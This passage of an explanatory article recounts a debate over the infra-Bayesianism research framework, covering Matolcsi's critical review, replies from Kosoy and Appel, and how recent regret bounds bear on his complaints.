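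Matolcsi wrote that he thought Kosoy agreed there was no strong evidence yet that the framework would be especially fruitful, and that she would be happy if someone found a better one. She still thought working out the mathematics was usually a better way to understand such questions than a lot of informal philosophical argument. In the discussion under the review, she cited work on zero-sum games and her own forthcoming bandit paper as evidence that good regret bounds were possible for natural classes of hypotheses.

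Matolcsi called the researchers' output impressive, given that the problems were hard and basically only two people had worked on the theory for a few years. But he advised new researchers to try building their own framework before studying this one, since the choice of infra-Bayesianism still rested largely on Kosoy's intuition.

Appel gave a more favourable assessment in a comment on the introduction to the sequence. Appel still endorsed the approach, kept finding new connections and clearer ways to see the theory, and could now explain much of it from scratch better than the existing posts did. This is evidence that the definitions fit together well, but Matolcsi was asking what they had made provable about agents.

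The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 address part of his complaint. They give an agent guarantees in worlds that none of its hypotheses fully describes, and a Bayesian agent with a single distribution for each hypothesis generally lacks such guarantees. But the bounds use ordinary sets of distributions, so they do little to justify the more complicated objects he had struggled with.
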